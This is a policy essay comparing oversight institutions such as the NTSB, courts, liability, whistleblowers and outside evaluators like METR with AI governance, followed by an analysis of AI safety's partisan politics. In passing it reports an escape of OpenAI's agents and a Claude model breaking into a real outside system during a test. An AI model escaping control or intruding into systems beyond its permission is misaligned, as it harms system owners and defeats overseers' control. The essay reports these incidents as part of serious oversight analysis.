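An agency can do a lot without the power to make rules. The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and a 1974 law made it independent so that it would not have to judge the department it belonged to. The law requires the transportation secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. An industry's promoters can tolerate the board because it cannot stop a product, but it is hard for them to ignore because it publishes its findings and their answers.

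FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives* quotes the board's claim that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80 percent of its 14,522 recommendations. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives an acceptance rate between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for every year from 1988 to 2008. Figures that steady are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year. For 2025, NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* counts 67 recommendations closed after an acceptable response and nine after an unacceptable one, an acceptance rate of 88 percent.

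These rates are less impressive than they look. The board grades the responses itself, and a small change counts as much as an expensive one. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in 2022, the board closed three recommendations because the manufacturer had revised its maintenance manual and sent operators a message. Before the ValuJet crash, the FAA had refused the board's advice on cargo holds, which would have cost much more to follow. Recipients usually act on the board's recommendations, but the rate does not show how often they do so when the changes are expensive.

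Accident investigators also start work only after an accident. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the transportation secretary acted immediately on urgent recommendations about the airspace around Reagan National Airport in Washington, but only after a collision there had killed 67 people.

Expert advisers can speak earlier, if the bodies they serve on survive. Congress wrote the reactor safety committee into law in 1957, and it outlived the Atomic Energy Commission. In 2025, President Trump could order the NRC to shrink the committee but not to abolish it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise on new technologies. The office closed in 1995 when Congress stopped funding it, although the law that established it remains in force.

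The NTSB has lost some of its protection. CBS News' *Trump White House fires Biden-appointed vice chair of NTSB* reported that the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's vice chair, in May 2025. The 1974 law allows a president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Democracy Forward, whose lawyers represent Brown, says the administration gave no such cause. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* lists his lawsuit as ongoing. The board still issued 131 recommendations in 2025, but that count can't show whether its remaining members became more cautious.

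### State and local authority

Companies that have won over both parties in Washington may still face fifty state legislatures and fifty attorneys general. The states' lawsuit against Meta is the strongest example, because it produced limits on teenagers' accounts that Congress had failed to pass.

States can act only where federal law leaves them room. Section 704 of the Telecommunications Act bars towns from restricting phone masts over health concerns if the masts meet federal emission limits. States may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants either, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new reactors until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste, because the state had given an economic reason. People with a safety concern may therefore have to present it as a financial one.

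State officials can be more lenient than federal ones. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule, so differences between banks could not explain the results. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings nearly twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners may have worried more about the local economy, and a governor whose state is home to most of the leading AI companies has the same reason to be lenient.

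Critics of state authority usually complain that companies must follow a patchwork of rules. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, responds that the leading states are in effect setting a national standard for AI, since Illinois built on the laws of California and New York. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for such laws. The three states' laws are similar, but other states don't have to copy them.

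### Courts that can demand reasons

A judge can send a decision back for a better explanation without knowing whether the technology is dangerous. This makes courts useful to people who have few political allies. The Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 is the best example, because it changed how the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed every plant. The 2021 ruling on phone radiation achieved much less. The judges left the old limits in force while the Federal Communications Commission reconsidered its reasons, so the commission lost nothing by delaying.

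The Supreme Court has made such cases harder to win. In a 1978 case about the Vermont Yankee reactor, it told judges not to make agencies follow procedures that Congress had not required. In 2025 it told them to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews. Both rulings addressed the problem that opponents can use a minor flaw in a review to hold up a project for years, even one that would reduce pollution. Judges can also block protections, as they did with many state laws on children's use of social media.

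Courts have had little federal AI policy to review because officials have mostly relied on voluntary agreements. The export order against Anthropic was compulsory, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirement that agencies justify their actions in court.

### Liability for harm

A victim can sue even when the regulator and both parties in Congress are content with an industry, and the victim's lawyers can then demand internal documents. Documents obtained this way revealed Meta's unpublished experiment on people who stopped using Facebook. Liability can survive even where federal law preempts state regulation. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law in the case of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium.

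Evidence from small aircraft, however, suggests that limiting manufacturers' liability can reduce accidents. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, partly because of the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents became less likely once an aircraft passed that age. Pilots and owners apparently took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. This finding probably applies best where the possible victim controls much of the risk, so it is a poor guide to an AI system that harms strangers.

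Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth. Chet Holifield objected to the nuclear liability cap on similar grounds in 1957, but the problem would exist even without a cap.

Accident investigations and lawsuits can interfere with each other. Congress bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, partly so that companies will cooperate with the board's investigations.

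### Incident reports and whistleblowers

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Washington. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their own company, but nobody warned TWA. The FAA set up a confidential reporting system the following year, then asked NASA to run it because pilots did not trust the FAA with reports of their mistakes. To encourage reporting, the FAA usually waives the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

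Reports prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and the operators misread what was happening, much as operators did at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had written a warning, but it never reached Three Mile Island. Before the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, officials had data showing that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other more than 15,000 times in about three years.

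Whistleblowers matter more where no reporting rules exist, as with Frances Haugen at Facebook. In October 2026 former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs why they had left over safety. The MPs put this evidence to the companies' representatives at the same session, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Whistleblowing works best when someone with access can check the story, because an employee may be wrong or may have seen only part of what the company knows.

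### Risk research with its own budget

Researchers who do not depend on the people promoting a technology for money can keep studying its risks after the subject becomes unwelcome. Federal scientists kept studying phone radiation and reported tumours in male rats in 2018. The Environmental Protection Agency's radiation group could not continue its work, because Congress had finished defunding it about twenty years earlier.

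Research can be independent even when industry helps fund it. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study air pollution, gets about half of its core budget from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. Their opposing interests made it harder for either side to get the answer it wanted. When industry groups attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths, the institute commissioned a reanalysis of the data, which confirmed the link in 2000.

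The Human Genome Project's ethics programme is the best evidence that funding alone is not enough, because it had guaranteed funding but no power over the sequencing. Guaranteed funding can also keep people working on a concern after the evidence for it has weakened.

### The self-driving car bill of 2017

These features last partly because Congress finds it hard to pass laws that would remove them, but the same difficulty can prevent it from adding protections. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on self-driving cars, by a voice vote without opposition, after its committee had approved it 54 to 0. The bill would have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet every federal safety standard, up from 2,500, and stopped states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving cars. In return, manufacturers would have had to send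 the federal road safety agency an assessment of their cars' safety.

A Senate committee approved a similar bill that October. Its sponsors needed every senator's consent to pass it quickly, and several Democrats objected, including Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal. They thought the technology was unproven and the bill took too much authority from the states. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The bill died at the end of that year.

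The senators preserved the states' powers by blocking the 2017 bill. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of the company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It is unclear whether California could have done this under the bill. But the states' powers had not protected Herzberg. Uber had moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016 after California insisted on a permit, and Arizona's governor welcomed them.

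The country also went without the bill's protections. Safety assessments stayed voluntary, and the road safety agency did not order companies to report crashes until June 2021. Similarly, the difficulty of passing an AI law in 2026 protected California's AI rules from preemption, but also protected AI companies from a federal power to block their models.

### What AI had by the end of 2026

By December 2026, several of these features were partly in place for AI. The Commerce Department had expert testers, but no law protected their centre. Among the state laws on frontier AI, only California's rules on incident reports and whistleblowers were in force.

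Britain's government testers had more money and staff, but companies' legal duties were no clearer there. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

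### Outside evaluation with the company's permission

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, provided some of the most detailed outside evidence about a leading AI company, although it had no legal right to enter any. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think the report's evidence established this. In one place, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one.

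Anthropic had the right to veto METR's next review, which covered the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is evidence of good faith, though outsiders might never learn of a vetoed review.

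Anthropic then gave METR much more access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as similar to an employee's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

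In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. Under the new terms, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing but had to trust METR's judgement of it.

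The access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders could not have found. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

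Preparing for outside readers also helped Anthropic find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed some that an earlier search had missed. These contained a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system during a test.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. But METR needs AI companies' cooperation to do its work, and it acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relations had shaped its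 process.

Parliament could not see the missing evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, reply under the same title). The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was enthusiastic about reactors, but it also had a legal right to be kept informed.

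The NTSB can't ground an aircraft, just as METR can't stop a model's release. Unlike METR, though, the NTSB can subpoena records, and the law lets it publish a company's confidential information when safety requires it. The board also relies on manufacturers' engineers in its investigations, but a manufacturer can't end an investigation by withdrawing them. Congress could give AI evaluators similar rights without giving them power over releases. Anthropic's worry that disclosure would help other developers would still be reasonable, so some of the evidence might have to go only to officials and legislators who had agreed to keep it confidential.

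### Limits of the comparison

Six technologies are too few for a statistical test, and the choice of cases depended partly on their outcomes. Nuclear power and social media have well-documented histories because people fought over them. Where officials quietly dismissed a concern, rightly or wrongly, there may be little record to study. The table measures whether work on a risk continued, not whether that work reduced harm. The evidence is mostly American, and some of these features would work differently in a country without strong state governments or courts that can overrule agencies.

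Several features also arrived together. The 1957 nuclear law introduced published advice, public hearings and a liability cap. In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission faced hostile courts, critical hearings and a more worried public within about three years, so nobody can say how much each contributed to its break-up.

The studies of bank examiners and old aircraft provide cleaner evidence, because one condition changed while most others stayed the same. But those studies were possible only because bank ratings and small-plane accidents are common enough to count. Researchers cannot test safeguards against catastrophic AI accidents this way, because no such accident has happened.

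## Whether safety needs both parties or one

Congress would have to pass a law to give AI evaluators a right of access, or to let officials block a dangerous model. People who want such laws disagree about how to get them. Some think AI safety must belong to neither party, while others think it will make no progress until one party can win elections by campaigning on it.

The argument for staying bipartisan has three premises:

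- A major law needs votes from both parties, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.
- Once a cause belongs to one party, the other party's voters and politicians turn against it.
- If one party passes a law alone, the other will undo it after winning power.

The argument for letting one party take up the cause also has three:

- When the leaders of both parties agree, voters who disagree with them have nobody to vote for.
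- The industry then faces no opponent with the power to investigate it and a reason to do so.
- A party spends time and money on a difficult cause only if it expects to gain from it.

The premise about votes is well supported. James Curry and Frances Lee's *The Limits of Party* (2020) found that majority parties in Congress since 1985 had failed on about half of their priorities and had usually needed votes from the minority party to achieve the rest.

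The premise that one party will repeal a law the other passed alone is weaker. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without a Republican vote, yet Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, when they held Congress and the presidency. By then, millions of people had health insurance they would have lost under repeal. A safety rule has no comparable group to defend it, because nobody can point to an accident it prevented.

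### Ozone and climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence but promised to stop making CFCs if it became convincing. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes for the remaining uses, then largely stopped around 1981, after Ronald Reagan's election made further rules unlikely.

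British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont accepted the idea of international limits and said it could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit from the switch because it was ahead of most competitors and a treaty would bind them too.

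Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to cut CFCs by half before the end of the century. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 on 14 March. On 24 March, after a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

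The agreement lasted. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, a few of them tried to repeal the ban on CFCs but failed. By the time of the unanimous vote, however, regulation and then the threat of more had already given the main producer a reason to want substitutes.

Climate change became more partisan over time. The Senate approved a United Nations climate treaty without a roll call in 1992, though the treaty set no binding limits. *A Widening Gap* (Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, 2008) tracked answers to a Gallup question about whether the effects of global warming had already begun. In the late 1990s, just under half of each party's supporters said yes. By 2008, about 76 percent of Democrats did, compared with about 42 percent of Republicans. Most of that gap came from the rise among Democrats, and the Republican share fell further in the next few years.

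Federal policy then shifted each time power changed hands. The House passed limits on emissions in 2009 with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on them, even though Democrats held 60 seats for part of that Congress. In 2022 Democrats passed about $370 billion of climate and energy spending with no Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans ended many of its tax credits ahead of schedule, with no Democratic votes, but kept those for nuclear power and batteries. The United States has also joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice.

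This comparison supports the bipartisan argument less than it seems to, because the two problems were not equally hard. A handful of companies made CFCs, while fossil fuels supplied about four fifths of the country's energy. The high cost of cutting fossil fuel use may have caused both the party conflict and the weak climate policy.

A later vote helps separate the two explanations. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In September 2022, a month after the party-line vote on climate spending, the Senate approved a treaty to phase down hydrofluorocarbons by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers had replacements ready and wanted the treaty. So even a Senate deeply divided over climate could agree on a climate treaty when producers stood to gain from it.

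AI has no good equivalent of the gases that replaced CFCs. The closest would be a way to build much safer models that are about as capable, which no company can yet offer. Like DuPont in 1986, Anthropic supports regulation that would also bind its competitors. But DuPont had other chemicals to sell if it gave up CFCs, while Anthropic has no comparable business outside AI.

### What happens when business is united

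If industry support makes agreement easy, united business opposition might make a law impossible. The political scientist Mark Smith tested this in *American Business and Political Power* (2000). He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from nearly every industry. The Chamber avoids taking sides when its members disagree, so a firm position suggested that business was united. Smith collected more than 2,000 issues from 1953 to 1996 on which the Chamber took a firm position, and recorded whether Congress did what the Chamber wanted.

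He then compared business's success over time with the party make-up of Congress and with public opinion, including an index of how much government Americans wanted. Business did well when public opinion had shifted in its favour and voters had elected sympathetic legislators, and badly otherwise. He found little evidence that its campaign money or lobbying capacity explained these results. His explanation is that the issues that unite business, such as taxes and pollution, also divide the parties and attract press coverage, so voters know whom to blame.

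This supports the case for partisanship, because in Smith's account open conflict between the parties gives voters their influence. But his data cover only issues that reached Congress, so keeping an idea off the agenda would not count as a win for business. Smith accepts that business can also change what voters want, for example by funding think tanks. And a general index of opinion does not measure what people thought about each bill.

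Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) reached a gloomier result with a more direct measure. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked which proposals the government adopted. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organised groups, the average citizen's preference had almost no separate effect. Critics reply that middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most policies, which makes it hard to tell whose view prevailed.

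Smith's finding applies only partly to AI. The AI companies are divided, and according to Smith, firms are most likely to succeed on narrower issues that few voters follow. Culpepper found much the same with company takeovers.

### How far voters agree about AI

Voters in both parties are wary. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited participants at random, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, the ratio of concerned to excited was about two to one.

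In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment.

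Support for rules was even broader in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month, 86 percent of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed this. Even if every opponent was a Republican, they would make up only about a third of the party's supporters. Slower development is a mild drawback, though, and some people might have answered differently if the pollsters had asked about losing a lead over China.

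The parties differ more in how strongly they feel. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked how serious the risks were.

| Share who agreed, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Roser) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

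There are also signs of a growing divide between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry has risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 percent. The gap therefore comes from liberals becoming more worried. The partisan gap on climate change mostly grew the same way in its first decade, before Republican belief fell. Advocates therefore have reason to watch the conservative figure, though two readings are too few to establish a trend.

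Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found Democrats ahead on the issue by 42 to 29 percent among registered voters, but respondents had to volunteer that they saw no difference between the parties. The Democratic lead seems to shrink when people can easily reject both parties.

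### The gap between elites and citizens

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between goals that most polls let them support together. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, including at least 2,000 in each country. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

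People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those that aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This effect was about four times as large as that of who wrote the rules or at what level. Americans were among those who favoured safety most, while the Chinese result was too uncertain to count as a preference. Whether people leaned left or right made no difference to what they chose.

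People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs also preferred safety, but less strongly than everyone else. They were not simply friendlier to the industry, because they also favoured government over company control more strongly than others did. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, and it needs repeating. They also recruited people from commercial online panels, a method Roser avoided. This matters less for the main result than for estimates of what a whole country thinks, because they varied the proposals at random.

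These elites are well-off people, not officials, so the NOTUS survey is a better comparison for Congress. Nearly 70 percent of the Republican members whom Mathur classified in that survey were positive about AI. Only about one in ten Republican voters were more excited than concerned about it. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that Republican politicians are much keener on AI than their voters are.

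### Why broad concern may not move legislators

Voters who want strict AI rules but vote on the cost of living give politicians no electoral reason to support those rules. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22 percent for the economy. In another poll, 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem.

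By contrast, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people can call many things a major factor, and *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters said so about corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for other reasons too.

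Brad Carson, who leads the super PAC network Public First, argues that a small group can still matter if it cares enough. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with guns and abortion, where single-issue voters could swing elections even though most voters never ranked either among their top issues. The comparison is plausible, but those single-issue voters had organisations that spent decades teaching them how each politician had voted, and AI voters have only begun to build anything similar.

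### How advocates disagree

Carson's network believes both parties have to take responsibility for AI safety, according to Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute. The network supports Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another. In a Democratic wave, its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. That result is weak evidence about whether the strategy works, but it leaves the network with fewer Republican allies than it had hoped for.

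Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, want to make the industry's money a political liability and to make Democrats the party that opposes it. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls these groups populists rather than safety advocates, because they worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. Guardrails Alliance campaigned against one Democrat, so its support for the party has limits.

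The same disagreement arose over the Great American AI Act. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that passing it would have started to build the federal institutions needed to govern AI. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the elections. The elections produced a Democratic Congress, which has not yet passed a better law.

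Experience with AI so far supports each side on different points. One party's control was enough to pass frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, but it was not enough to pass the stronger versions. Democrats needed Republican help to stop the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws.

### What to look for in the next Congress

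Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. A federal AI law will therefore need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. The majority party can still hold hearings and demand documents by itself. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised to call AI chief executives before Congress if Democrats won the House.

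The strongest evidence for the argument that safety needs both parties would be a law that lets officials block a model, passes with many votes from both parties, and survives the next change of president. A law that overrides state rules and leaves safety to company promises would be evidence against it, even if the vote was unanimous, because the parties would have agreed to absorb safety concerns into their support for the industry.

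The partisan argument would gain support if Republicans changed their position after Democrats forced recorded votes or published damaging documents, as happened when Carl Levin released the Goldman Sachs emails. The evidence would be stronger if those Republicans held competitive seats. If Democrats campaign on AI and conservative concern then drops well below 44 percent, the warning from climate politics will look right.

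Democrats may also divide on AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect this because the Democrats who won are of many different kinds and agree on little about AI. If a Democratic House never votes on a strong safety bill, having a Republican president will not be a sufficient excuse, since the House can pass a bill without Trump's consent.
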